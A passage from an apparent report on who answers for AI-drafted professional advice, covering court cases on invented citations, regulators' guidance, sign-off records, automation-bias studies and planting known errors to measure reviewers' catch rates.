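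The signer's responsibility continues after the document goes out. The council's solicitor wrote that he couldn't find the five cases, and the man's solicitor asked the barrister for copies. She never sent them. She drafted a reply that played them down as "cosmetic errors", and the solicitor approved it once "I" and "me" had been changed to "we", which made her excuse the position of his whole office. The High Court of Justice found his response inadequate. It also described an American case in which a judge pointed out two invented citations, and the lawyers removed only those two before refiling the brief with many other invented citations still in it. A signer who learns of one invented source should recheck every source in the document.

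The court can criticise a lawyer publicly, make her pay costs she caused, refer her to her regulator or begin proceedings for contempt, which carries up to two years in prison. She is in contempt only if she knows that the material is false or has no honest belief that it is true, so carelessness isn't enough. The solicitor in the £89.4 million case hadn't realised that the citations were false. He avoided contempt proceedings, but the judges referred him to the SRA. They thought public criticism alone would rarely be a sufficient response.

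The American Bar Association takes a similar view in Formal Opinion 512, its 2024 guidance on generative AI: "Regardless of the level of review the lawyer selects, the lawyer is fully responsible" (quoted in the National Law Review's *Attorney Accountability Is the Missing Layer in Legal AI*, 2026). In May 2026, the regulator of barristers in England and Wales issued similar guidance, under which a barrister can't excuse an error by pointing out that it came from an AI tool (McArdle and Benz, *AI accountability in professional services*, 2026).

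### What makes it more than a formality

A signature protects the client only if the signer could have found a serious error and stopped the letter from going out. To do that, she needs to know the subject, see the evidence, have enough time and be free to refuse to sign.

American brokerage firms have long had to match the signer to the subject. *2210. Communications with the Public*, a rule of the industry's self-regulatory body, FINRA, requires an "appropriately qualified registered principal" to approve each retail communication before the firm uses it. A registered principal is a supervisor licensed for a particular kind of business. One whose licence covers investment companies and variable contracts can't approve a communication about a business development company, a fund that typically invests in smaller businesses, because, FINRA explains, such a fund isn't registered as an investment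 company. A supervisor who had never studied these funds might see little difference between the two products. A law firm could do the same by listing the subjects on which each partner may sign.

The signer also needs to know something about the tool. The ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, updated its code of ethics in July 2025. According to Kingsley Napley's *When AI gets it wrong* (2025), the code warns accountants about using technology that they lack the information or expertise to explain. A workable reading is that the signer should know what the tool did, which sources it used and what mistakes it tends to make. A strict reading would rule out most of these tools, because nobody can fully explain why a language model chose a particular sentence.

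Access to evidence means being able to open the sources and the client's file. In her defence, the trainee barrister pointed to her lack of textbooks and subscription services. The High Court of Justice gave this little weight, because she could have searched the National Archives' website or gone to a law library. The excuse would be stronger in the auditor's case, where the old text of the statute is hard to find. A firm that advises on past events should therefore give its signers a reliable source of earlier versions of the law. If the signer can't open the version that applies, she should hold the letter back or tell the client what she couldn't confirm.

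Firms can work out whether their signers have enough time. If the checks on an ordinary letter take 25 minutes, a seven-hour day has room for 16 letters. A partner who receives 40 would need more than 16 hours, so the firm has in effect forced her to either delay most of them or sign them without checking.

In the housing case, the paralegal who sent the email about "cosmetic errors" had no authority to change it or refuse to send it. The barrister had written the words and the solicitor had approved them, but anyone reading the email would have thought it was the paralegal's. The High Court of Justice found that she wasn't at fault in any way.

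A firm can test a signer's authority by asking what happens when she refuses to sign. If a manager can still send the advice under her name, she has no real authority. The firm should let someone more senior overrule her only if that person signs in her place.

### How the professions compare

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, goes into the most detail about reviewing AI output. It published its guidance on 30 March 2026, and *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (FRC, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI* (Hinks, 2026) reports the FRC's message that people remain accountable for audit quality.

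The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) calls for reviewers who are competent to spot the AI tool's likely errors, and some uses may need a specialist. Reviewers should judge whether the output is complete, accurate, consistent and suited to its purpose, and whether it fits what they know about the company. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor uses a tool that summarises board minutes. She notes in the audit file that she used it and how its output affected her further work and conclusions. The firm keeps the rest of the documentation about the tool centrally.

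FINRA's rule is less specific to AI but more exact about records. The records must include a copy of the communication, the name of the principal who approved it, the approval date, and the dates of first and last use, according to *FINRA Rule 2210*, a summary by Smarsh, which sells record-keeping software. The table compares these rules with the lawyers' duties.

| Profession | Who approves or answers | What they must check | What they record | If they don't | Written for AI? |
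|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers in England and Wales (High Court of Justice) | The lawyer who relies on the research, whoever did it | AI research against authoritative sources | No set form | Costs, referral to the regulator, or contempt if she knew | No, older duties applied to AI |
| US lawyers (ABA Opinion 512) | The lawyer | The work, at a level of review she selects | No set form | Professional discipline or court sanctions | Yes, as guidance on older duties |
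| UK auditors (FRC) | Competent reviewers, with the firm still accountable | Completeness, accuracy, consistency and fit with the company | Use of the tool and its effect on the audit | No separate penalty, but auditing standards still apply | Yes |
| US brokerage firms (FINRA) | A qualified principal, before use | The communication, against FINRA's content standards | Copy, approver, approval date, first and last use | Discipline by FINRA | No |

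The older rules don't always fit an advisory chatbot. FINRA defines a retail communication as written material that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. If a rule-based chatbot shows the same prepared answer to 26 retail investors in that time, the answer seems to meet the definition, so a principal should approve it first. A language model may word every answer differently, so a thousand investors could receive the same wrong advice in a thousand versions, each sent to one person. The definition much less clearly requires anyone to approve those answers in advance, although the harm would be the same.

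McArdle and Benz place RICS, with its named surveyor, at the more prescriptive end of the professions they cover.

### How firms assign responsibility

RSM's written policy is that every deliverable is the product of the individual who created it. Sergio de la Fe, who leads its digital work, told Accounting Today that the firm can trace any AI output to a specific professional, who takes ownership of it. KPMG holds its professionals responsible for what their AI assistants produce. It also requires a person to review any output it uses in its business, even internally.

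OJ Laos of Armanino extends responsibility to everybody who touches the system, including its developers and trainers, and says it is "not just a discrete human". This might encourage a developer to report a fault they would otherwise leave to the accountants. But a client with a wrong tax letter has no obvious person to call, so a firm that shares responsibility this widely still needs one name on each letter.

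None of the firms gives evidence that its stated policy reduces errors. RSM's rule settles in advance whose work a deliverable is, which can prevent an argument later, but it doesn't give that person more time to check the work.

Some firms use software that requires a decision from the reviewer. Fieldguide, which sells audit software, told Accounting Today that its program can't continue until the user accepts or rejects each suggestion. Accepting takes one click, but correcting the AI's work can take five to fifteen minutes, according to Botkeeper's founder, who found that people tend to let mistakes go for this reason. A firm could reduce the temptation by letting the signer return a draft with one click and a short reason, so that the drafter has to correct it.

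### A useful sign-off record

The National Law Review's opinion piece proposes that lawyers approve AI drafts inside the firm's document system, which would show colleagues who approved each draft and when, so that they could reuse it with confidence. The piece offers no evidence that this works, and reuse has a serious weakness because approved work can go out of date. Suppose a lawyer approved the letter about signed objections in June 2024, when it was correct. A colleague who finds it the following March might trust it because it has a name and an approval date, and send a new client outdated advice.

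To prevent this, the record also needs the as-of date, the versions of the sources and a date after which nobody should reuse the advice without rechecking it. Here is a possible record for the auditor's case, with invented names.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Advice | Letter on how much the company can recover from its auditor |
| Signer | Maria Brandt, partner, company law |
| Drafter | Jonas Keller, associate |
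| Date signed | 5 October 2026 |
| As-of date | 10 March 2020 (audit certificate for the 2019 financial year) |
| Source versions | Section 323 of the Commercial Code as in force on 10 March 2020; transitional rule in the Introductory Act, read on 2 October 2026 |
| AI system | Drafting tool, release 4.2, with the vendor's model version of 1 September 2026; wrote the paragraph on liability |
| Checks done | Read both provisions in full; confirmed from the 2019 accounts that the company was large and unlisted; compared the loss with the cap |
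| Corrections | Cap changed from €1.5 million to €1 million |
| Reservations | The loss of €1.2 million is the client's own figure; nobody has yet searched the auditor's emails for signs of intent |
| Re-check | Before filing a claim, and no later than 5 January 2027; immediately if evidence of intent appears |

The date signed and the as-of date are more than six years apart. If the form had only one box for "date", the drafter might enter today's date and apply today's cap.

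The entry for checks should describe what the signer did, because "reviewed" could mean that she read two provisions and the accounts or that she glanced at the letter. The reservations should also appear in the client's letter, because the company may be relying on a loss figure that nobody has tested.

If a tool turns out to have a fault, a record of the model version lets the firm find the letters it drafted with that version. The model's name alone may not be enough, as DeepSeek's customers found when existing names began to point to a newer model. The FRC advises firms to monitor updates to a tool's components and control whether and how they deploy them. A firm may also choose to recertify a tool by repeating its tests of whether the tool works as intended. The FRC's reasons for recertifying include an update that materially changes performance, a new use, observed errors, a revised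 auditing standard and the passage of time.

The re-check date has to suit the subject. If the lawyer had set a six-month re-check date for her June 2024 letter, a colleague would have looked at it again in December, after the official gazette had published the change due to take effect on 1 January. With a twelve-month date, the letter would have appeared usable for more than five months after it became wrong. A re-check date only limits how long a mistake can last, so the firm must still watch for amendments before then. For the auditor's letter, the law on a 2020 certificate is unlikely to change, but the evidence might.

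A full record takes time too. If each takes four minutes, the records for 40 letters a day take two hours and 40 minutes. The firm can reduce this by dividing the paperwork as the FRC does, keeping the tool's test results, known weaknesses and model versions in a central register and citing the relevant entry in each letter's record. For a routine letter, the signer could then record only her name, the two dates, the source version, her checks and a re-check date.

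Good records can also protect people who did their work properly. The first judge in the housing case couldn't tell who had written the paralegal's email. The High Court of Justice later saw call notes and internal emails showing that the paralegal had repeatedly asked for the missing cases and followed the solicitor's instructions. In the £89.4 million case, another barrister had reviewed the documents and advised against the application. The court heard that nobody had noted his advice, and the people involved disagreed about what he had said.

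The trainee barrister had deleted her own list of cases by the time of the hearing. She said a senior colleague had advised her to do so and to use a recognised legal search engine. She was right to stop using an unreliable list, but without it she couldn't show the court where the invented cases had come from. A firm should keep the drafts, prompts and sources behind a faulty letter until it has finished investigating.

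McArdle and Benz expect that undocumented AI use may cause problems when a client makes a claim, and that evidence of supervision may make a firm easier to insure. They say an insurer may ask, among other things, whether the firm approved the tool, trained its staff and checked the outputs.

### When the signer could not have caught the error

Suppose a law firm keeps its own store of statutes, and a failed update leaves the old Section 574b marked as current. In March 2025 an associate uses AI to draft a letter telling a landlord that a tenant's emailed objection is invalid. He checks the statute in the store and finds the old rule that an objection must be made in a signed letter. The partner makes the same check and signs off, and the landlord loses in court. Either lawyer could also have checked the government's website, but the firm had told its staff to rely on the store.

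The best argument for holding the partner responsible is that the client needs one person who can't pass the blame on. The partner accepted the work, presented it as her advice and could have held it back. If she could avoid responsibility by blaming the software, partners would have less reason to question its output. English solicitors are already accountable for work that others do on their behalf, and the judges saw no difference between AI research and a trainee's.

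That comparison is limited because a partner can get to know a trainee, give him easier work and notice when he seems unsure, but she can't judge a store of statutes that way. After a failed update, 12 partners might each sign five affected letters, all of which would look normal to them. The person who maintains the store could have found the fault with one test question on the day the law changed. If the firm disciplines all 12 partners but doesn't fix the store, the next partner will make the same mistake.

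The main argument for making the firm responsible is that it chose the tool, told staff to trust it and decided how many letters each partner should sign. The FRC explains that audit firms usually can't examine a language model's training data, which may affect how much testing they need to do. One reason it gives for a firm to set tighter rules on how staff use a tool is that reviewers may not reliably find the tool's errors. Many firms may not yet be meeting this responsibility. According to Kingsley Napley, the FRC found in June 2025 that the six largest UK audit firms lacked up-to-date certification and monitoring for AI-driven tools.

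But if the firm always takes the blame, a partner may sign more readily. Naming only "the firm" in a disciplinary hearing is also too vague, because a regulator that wants to change behaviour has to identify the people who bought the tool or set the workload.

The case for blaming the associate is weaker. He was closest to the draft, and he alone may know what he asked the AI system and which of its answers he discarded. He should answer for hiding any of this. But he can't choose the store or refuse to use it, and someone more experienced is supposed to review his work. Making him bear the loss would also give him a reason to hide his doubts.

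The housing case suggests a way to divide responsibility. The barrister and the law centre that employed the solicitor each had to pay the council £2,000. The first judge thought the whole legal team, including the solicitors, was responsible for getting the claim right. The High Court was more selective about professional discipline. It referred the solicitor to the SRA over his response to the council's warning and the steps he took to make sure the barrister was competent. Its list of matters for the SRA to consider, which wasn't exhaustive, didn't include his original failure to look up her citations. It also asked the barristers' regulator to consider whether those training her had supervised her properly. She said nobody had checked any of her written work, which her chambers disputed.

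So a client's right to compensation and an individual's blame can be separate questions. In the landlord's case, the firm should compensate the client without waiting to find out who was careless. The partner should answer for any check she recorded but didn't do, and for signing if she had reason to doubt the store. If she did what the firm asked and had no such reason, the blame belongs to whoever ran the store without testing it. This arrangement depends on honest records, because without them every signer could claim that the error was impossible to see.

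It helps less in a small practice, where one person may choose the tool, write the prompt and sign the letter. A small practice also cannot expect much sympathy for being short of staff. The law centre was an overstretched charity, and the judges replied that this arguably made professional standards even more important. They also called on managing partners and heads of chambers to take "practical and effective measures" so that everyone providing legal services understands and meets their duties when using AI. In future hearings of this kind, lawyers can expect the court to ask whether their leaders have taken these measures.

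## Why reviewers miss errors and how to measure it

The New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell already had many of the measures that the English judges wanted from legal employers. Before its lawyers can use generative AI, they must complete two training modules, which include the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". Yet in April 2026 the firm filed a motion in a bankruptcy court that contained invented and misquoted authorities. An opposing law firm found the errors, according to CNA's *Sullivan & Cromwell law firm apologizes for AI 'hallucinations' in court filing*.

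In its letter to the judge, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) described two failures. First, its manual requires lawyers to check every AI-generated answer and citation independently, but the people who prepared the motion didn't follow the AI policy. Second, the firm's general citation review missed the invented citations, along with other errors that appear to be at least partly human. The corrections affect 21 paragraphs of the motion. When the firm reread its other filings in the case, it found more mistakes that its review had missed, such as wrong paragraph numbers, which it didn't attribute to AI.

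### Deloitte's reports

Deloitte has given two accounts of a similar failure in Australia. The federal employment department paid Deloitte A$440,000 to review the computer system behind automated welfare penalties. The 237-page report, delivered in July 2025, cited books and articles that don't exist and attributed an invented quote to a judge. Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* says Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at Sydney University, became suspicious when he saw a colleague credited with a book he had never heard of.

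In a letter of 2 September 2025, later released by Australia's Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte explained that staff had used AI at the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Staff had reviewed the output, and this review "corrected some errors" but not all. Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) apologised because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both statements can be true if staff made some check but not the required one. The remedy depends on whether staff skipped a good check, which the firm must then enforce, or carried out a check that still missed the errors, which the firm must replace.

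The client's check couldn't have found the invented books, which had no links to test. Three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems, nine about broken links and three about page numbers (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). The official also didn't know that AI had been used on the citations, because Deloitte hadn't followed its own policy on telling the client, according to a later letter from the department (2025).

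Deloitte's first recheck also missed the invented quotation in the body of the report. On 22 August the firm assured the department that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the department forwarded a journalist's question about the quotation.

Fortune (2025) later reported on fabricated research in a million-dollar Deloitte report for a Canadian government. It remains unclear which check failed.

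Another case followed despite the publicity. In October 2026 the government of Western Australia ordered Deloitte to correct a report on merging universities after "internet sleuths" found errors, according to Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026). The report contained invented references and gave the total of A$514 million and A$145 million as A$399 million instead of A$659 million. It also used a name that Curtin University had dropped in 2010, according to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks Deloitte compensation over report errors*. Redoing the addition would have revealed the wrong total. It is again unclear which of Deloitte's checks failed.

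### What a count of court cases leaves out

Outsiders exposed most of these errors, so the known cases are a poor guide to how many errors remain hidden. Legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database, the best-known count of AI errors in court, has the same problem. It listed more than 1,300 cases by early 2026.

That number can't be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many court filings AI has helped to draft. If the total were a million, 1,300 would be about one in 770. If it were 20 million, 1,300 would be about one in 15,000. A rising count could mean that lawyers are checking less, that more of them are using AI, or that judges and opponents are looking harder. The database also includes people who represented themselves, and those cases may have had no professional reviewer.

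The count is an even weaker measure of stale advice. If a lawyer cites last year's version of a statute and nobody in court notices, no judge will write a decision about it.

### Automation bias

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) of work on automation bias in aviation, medicine and the military. The review's explanation is that people have limited attention and tend to give less of it to checking a machine that usually works.

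Planting errors is the clearest way to test for the bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 physicians to two groups and gave everyone six written cases. The first group saw ChatGPT-4o's ordinary recommendations, while the second saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training evidently didn't make them immune, but the trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show how much the training helped.

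In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied errors that the AI system made by itself. They asked 46 physicians 16 questions each about skin disease. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer and sources from a retrieval system called CORA and could revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. Those averages include the cases where CORA was wrong.

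| Physicians' answers | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing CORA's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Correct afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

The system helped overall because it was usually right. But when it was wrong, physicians who had been right on 48 decisions ended up right on only 31. A firm that measured only average accuracy would miss this loss.

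The study is limited evidence about professional review. The physicians answered exam-style questions, nobody's treatment depended on the result, and the researchers didn't randomly assign the errors. CORA also ran on Llama-4 Scout, a weaker model than the best available in 2026. Comparable evidence on lawyers and accountants is scarce, so applying these rates to them is partly guesswork.

The choice of denominator can make the bias look small. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. In 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%), they adopted a wrong AI answer that could have harmed the patient. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations. If all 12 were among those, the pathologists made this error in 10% of the observations where the AI was wrong.

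### Fluent text and convincing sources

A language model writes wrong answers as smoothly as right ones, so reviewers don't see the clumsy wording that might prompt them to check. Asking for an explanation may not help. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. It also describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

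Citations had a particularly strong effect in the study by Chanda and colleagues. When physicians had started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions if none of CORA's sources seemed to support the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and cases with convincing sources may have been harder. Still, the result is worrying for stale advice, which often has a genuine but outdated source behind it.

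### Too little time

Even an alert, well-informed reviewer may have no time to use her knowledge. In a Delaware case, a brief contained AI-fabricated authorities, and the lawyer acting as local counsel said he had received it at the last minute. The judge found that he and two other lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

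An older case shows how little review a signature can involve. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to open a patient's file. An algorithm flagged the requests and doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the report and said that the process concerned payment after treatment, so it didn't deny anyone care.

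AI can create the same pressure without anyone intending it. Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day to review 24 drafts, or 15 minutes each. If AI doubles the number of drafts to 48 and the firm adds no reviewers, she has 7.5 minutes each. Reading a draft takes five minutes in either case, so her time for checking sources falls from ten minutes to two and a half. If 10% of drafts contain a serious error and her catch rate falls from 70% to 35%, she goes from missing about 0.7 serious errors a day to missing about 3.1. These figures are illustrative, and a firm can substitute its own.

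### Loss of practice

People who stop doing a task may become worse at checking it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28% of patients before AI was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

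A law firm could face a slower version of the problem. A partner who spent years looking up statutes knows where old versions and transitional rules are easy to miss. An associate who has always started from an AI draft may never learn this, even though he will be the reviewer in ten years.

### Knowledge as old as the model's

The most serious weakness in reviewing for outdated advice is that the reviewer may have learned the same old rule as the model. Suppose a lawyer qualified in 2015 and hasn't read about the 2025 amendment to Section 574b. She reads in the draft that a tenant's objection needs a signature, as she remembers. Even if she is rested, sceptical and unhurried, nothing in the draft surprises her, so she has no particular reason to check the statute.

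A reviewer who shares the draft's mistake can't correct it from memory, and the counts from Chanda and colleagues suggest that review achieves little in this situation. In 44 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, the physician had also been wrong beforehand, and none of those 44 ended with a correct answer. The study didn't test outdated knowledge, and the physicians were judging the sources in front of them instead of researching the question afresh.

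Review is weakest just after a rule changes, when models are also least likely to have learned the new rule. Suppose that shortly after a statute is amended, eight of a firm's 20 lawyers know about the change, and they catch the old rule 90% of the time. The other 12 catch it only when they look up the statute, which they do in one case in five. If each lawyer reviews the same number of drafts, the firm catches 48% of the errors. A year later, when 18 of the 20 know, it catches 83%. Requiring reviewers to record which version of the statute they opened would help more than telling them to be careful, because it doesn't depend on their having doubts.

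### When a better model gives no better advice

A more accurate model should mean fewer errors reach clients, but it can also make reviewers less attentive. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI advice to physicians, warns that high accuracy can increase the risk that people accept the remaining errors. The table uses illustrative figures to show how less attentive review could cancel out the benefit of a more accurate model.

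| Per 1,000 drafts | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious error | 100 (10%) | 40 (4%) |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 70 (70%) | 10 (25%) |
| Errors that reach clients | 30 (3%) | 30 (3%) |
| Drafts read for each error caught | 14 | 100 |

If the reviewer had kept catching 70% of errors, she would have missed only 12 with the better model. But she now reads 100 drafts for each error she finds, so on most days she has no reason to expect one. Visual search experiments show a similar effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did.

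A fall to 25% isn't inevitable. A firm could use the time saved on routine errors to check versions and client facts more thoroughly, and catch a larger share of errors than before. Without measuring that share, the firm can't tell whether it has risen or fallen, because the reviewer finds fewer errors either way.

### Can a weak check do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. He argues that requiring oversight can make matters worse, because it makes flawed systems look acceptable and officials then adopt tools they might otherwise have rejected. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm.

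Even an imperfect reviewer helps clients if the firm would have used the same system without review. In the example above, she stops ten errors that would have reached them. But review can leave clients worse off if the firm accepts a less accurate system because of it. Suppose the firm could have waited for a system with a 2% error rate, but released one with a 4% error rate only because a person would review its output. If the reviewer catches 25% of the errors, clients get errors in 3% of cases, instead of the 2% they would have had from the better system without review.

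A licence doesn't guarantee that a professional will catch an AI system's errors, as the experiments with physicians show, even if licensed professionals know more than the officials many of these policies cover and have more to lose. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined results from 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people alone outperformed the AI system. More recently, two randomised trials described in *AI Consilium* found that physicians working with AI didn't automatically outperform the AI alone. The case for relying on licensed professionals is therefore strongest where they have something the system lacks, such as the client's file or the current statute.

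In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish compares the person nearest an automated system, such as a reviewer, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, that person takes more of the blame than the system or its makers, although she may have had little control over it.

In Deloitte's Australian case, both individuals and the firm took some of the blame. *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025) reports that the partner responsible for the report was leaving the firm, and that the head of the employment department believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet AI output. A senator objected that removing "one bad apple" wouldn't change the firm's culture. Deloitte also apologised and repaid part of its fee.

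A professional can reply to Elish that clients pay professionals to take responsibility. Holding a reviewer responsible for an error is fair if she had a realistic chance of finding it and could have held the advice back. It is harder to defend if the firm's reviewers miss seven in ten outdated rules in tests, because most of her colleagues would have missed the same error. Some managers would add that blame makes people careful. That justifies blame only if the extra errors people catch outweigh the mistakes they become afraid to report.

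### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A firm can find out which errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in the work they review. Airports do this by adding artificial images of weapons to X-rays of bags and recording how many the screeners report. A firm that gives legal advice might plant the following errors.

| Planted error | Example | What counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|
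| Outdated rule | Reject a tenant's email of March 2025 for lack of a signature | The reviewer finds the 2025 text |
| Current rule applied to old events | Apply the €1.5 million cap to an audit certified in 2020 | She finds the €1 million cap |
| Real source, wrong claim | Cite a genuine section for an exception it doesn't contain | She identifies the mismatch |
| Invented source | Add a court decision that doesn't exist | She reports that she can't find it |
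| Wrong client fact | Describe a listed company as unlisted | She corrects it from the file |
| No error | Leave a sound draft unchanged | She approves it |

The best errors to plant are ones the firm's own system has made, since invented ones may be too easy to catch. A specialist should confirm that each planted draft contains only the intended error and that the answer key is still current. The test also needs sound drafts, because otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by rejecting everything. Some sound drafts should rely on an old rule that is correct, so that she can't succeed by objecting to every old date.

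The firm should tell reviewers that it tests them by planting errors in some drafts, but not which ones. It should keep these test drafts rare, perhaps two in every hundred, because reviewers who come across an error in every fifth draft will look harder than usual. The test drafts should be for fictional clients, and the software must block them from being sent even after sign-off. Once the reviewer has made her decision on a test draft, the firm should tell her what the error was.

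Returning a draft should count as a catch only if the reviewer identifies the error. A reviewer who sends back the letter about the tenant's email because of a spelling mistake has missed the outdated rule. The firm should also record how long she spent and whether she opened the source, which helps distinguish lack of time from lack of knowledge. If she spent 20 minutes and consulted a commentary from 2023, a lighter workload wouldn't have helped.

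Planting the same error more than once is worthwhile, because even a person looking specifically for wrong citations can catch an error on one page and miss it on another. Papers released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show this happening after the scandal, when somebody checked Deloitte's citations one by one. The report had given the wrong number for an ombudsman's report in several footnotes. The checker flagged the mistake in two of them and marked the citation accurate in two others.

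### Reading the results

Suppose a firm plants 20 errors of each of three types over a year. The last column shows the range of true catch rates that fit each result with 95% confidence. The numbers are illustrative.

| Error | Caught | Catch rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| Wrong calculation | 15 of 20 | 75% | 51% to 91% |
| Outdated rule | 6 of 20 | 30% | 12% to 54% |
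| All | 39 of 60 | 65% | 52% to 77% |

The overall rate of 65% depends on the mix of errors the firm chose to plant. If 70% of the errors in its real drafts are outdated rules, 20% are calculations and 10% are invented sources, its reviewers catch only about 45% of those errors. Managers should therefore look at each type separately, and shouldn't take a good score on invented sources as evidence that reviewers catch outdated rules.

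The firm can also estimate how many errors reached clients. Suppose its reviewers corrected six outdated rules in 1,000 real drafts. At a 30% catch rate, those drafts contained about 20 outdated rules, of which about 14 reached clients. The plausible range is wide, from about five to 44, but the estimate is still useful because even the lowest figure means that some clients have wrong advice.

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence. A team that catches all ten planted errors could have a true catch rate as low as 74%, because a team with that rate would still catch all ten about one time in 20. To show with the same confidence that its rate is at least 95%, the team would have to catch 59 out of 59. The firm should avoid ranking individual reviewers on five errors each, because much of the order will be due to chance.

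Very low rejection rates are even harder to interpret. If a reviewer rejects five of 1,000 drafts, all for good reasons, either the drafts are excellent or she is missing most of the errors. A specialist could recheck 200 of the drafts she approved, looking up every source from scratch. If he finds six serious errors, about 30 probably remain among all those she approved, so she caught only about one in seven. If he finds none, up to 15 could still remain, and her catch rate could be as low as 25%. But if she also catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the drafts are probably good.

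The same ambiguity affects Utah's 98% agreement target for Legion's psychiatric prescriptions. An accurate system could meet the target, but a mediocre one could too if the reviewing physicians approve almost everything. The state could tell the two apart by adding some fictional patients whose prescriptions should not be renewed.

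## Noticing that a standard has changed and finding the advice it affects

A firm has to learn of rule changes itself, preferably before they take effect, because it can't rely on its reviewers to notice them. It also has to find everything in its system that still contains the old rules.

### Listing the sources and what depends on them

The firm should start by listing every standard the system relies on. RICS already requires surveying firms to keep a register of AI systems with review dates, but a firm also needs a register of the law and guidance behind the system's answers. The entry for Section 574b might look like this, with invented names and numbers.

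| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source standard | Section 574b of the German Civil Code (form of a tenant's objection) |
| Owner | Lena Hartmann, tenancy lawyer; deputy Paul Stein |
| Version in use | Text in force since 1 January 2025 |
| Earlier version | Signed letter required; kept for questions about earlier objections |
| Notices | Federal law gazette; tenancy judgments of the Federal Court of Justice |
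| Last and next check | 1 October 2026; 2 November 2026 |
| Rules | Validity of an objection (rule 14); deadline reminder (rule 22) |
| Prompt | Line 9, on emails and signatures |
| Documents and templates | Statute file; landlords' guide, page 6; reply to a tenant's objection |
| Client data | The field "form of objection" |
| Test questions | 31 to 34 |
| Advice already sent | Letters tagged 574b |

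The owner should know the subject well enough to judge a change. She also needs a deputy, because the law may change while she is on holiday. "Version in use" means the version the system applies today, even if a newer one exists.

The easiest approach for a system that is already running is to trace each rule, prompt line and template back to its source. If nobody can identify the source, a specialist should review the item straight away, because nobody will know when it goes out of date. Staff should search for words such as "signature" and "email" as well as the section number, because a template might ask the tenant to "reply by signed letter" without mentioning Section 574b. Nobody can list what a language model learned about the section in training, so staff have to use the test questions to check whether the model still gives the old rule.

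One source can also depend on another. Wilhelmi and colleagues studied rheumatology chatbots that drew on a guideline that lagged behind drug approvals. The entry for that guideline should therefore name the medicines regulator as a second source to watch. The entry for Section 323 should also name the Introductory Act, because that Act contains a transitional rule.

The owner then subscribes to notices from every body that issues or interprets the standard. The notices should go to a shared mailbox so that they still reach the firm after the owner leaves. An empty mailbox may mean that nothing has changed or that the subscription has lapsed, so on the date of the next check somebody should open the source and compare it with the version in use.

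### Changes that a feed of new legislation would miss

The first tool many firms will think of is a feed that sends them each new act. It is useful for amendments, but several other kinds of change can make advice wrong.

| Change | Example | Would the feed show it? | What else to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Tenants may object by email | Yes | The gazette itself |
| Delayed commencement | The gazette published that change in October 2024, but it took effect in January 2025 | On publication, but not on the day it takes effect | A calendar entry for the start date |
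| Transitional rule | The old liability cap still covers audits of earlier financial years | Only if someone reads the whole act | The act's closing provisions and any introductory act |
| Expiry | A temporary tax credit ends | Usually not | End dates in current statutes |
| Court ruling | An appeal court rejects a lower court's reading | No | Judgments and pending appeals |
| Professional guidance | A new guideline lowers a treatment threshold | No | The professional or standards body |
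| Client event | A client moves, marries or starts a new line of business | No | The client |

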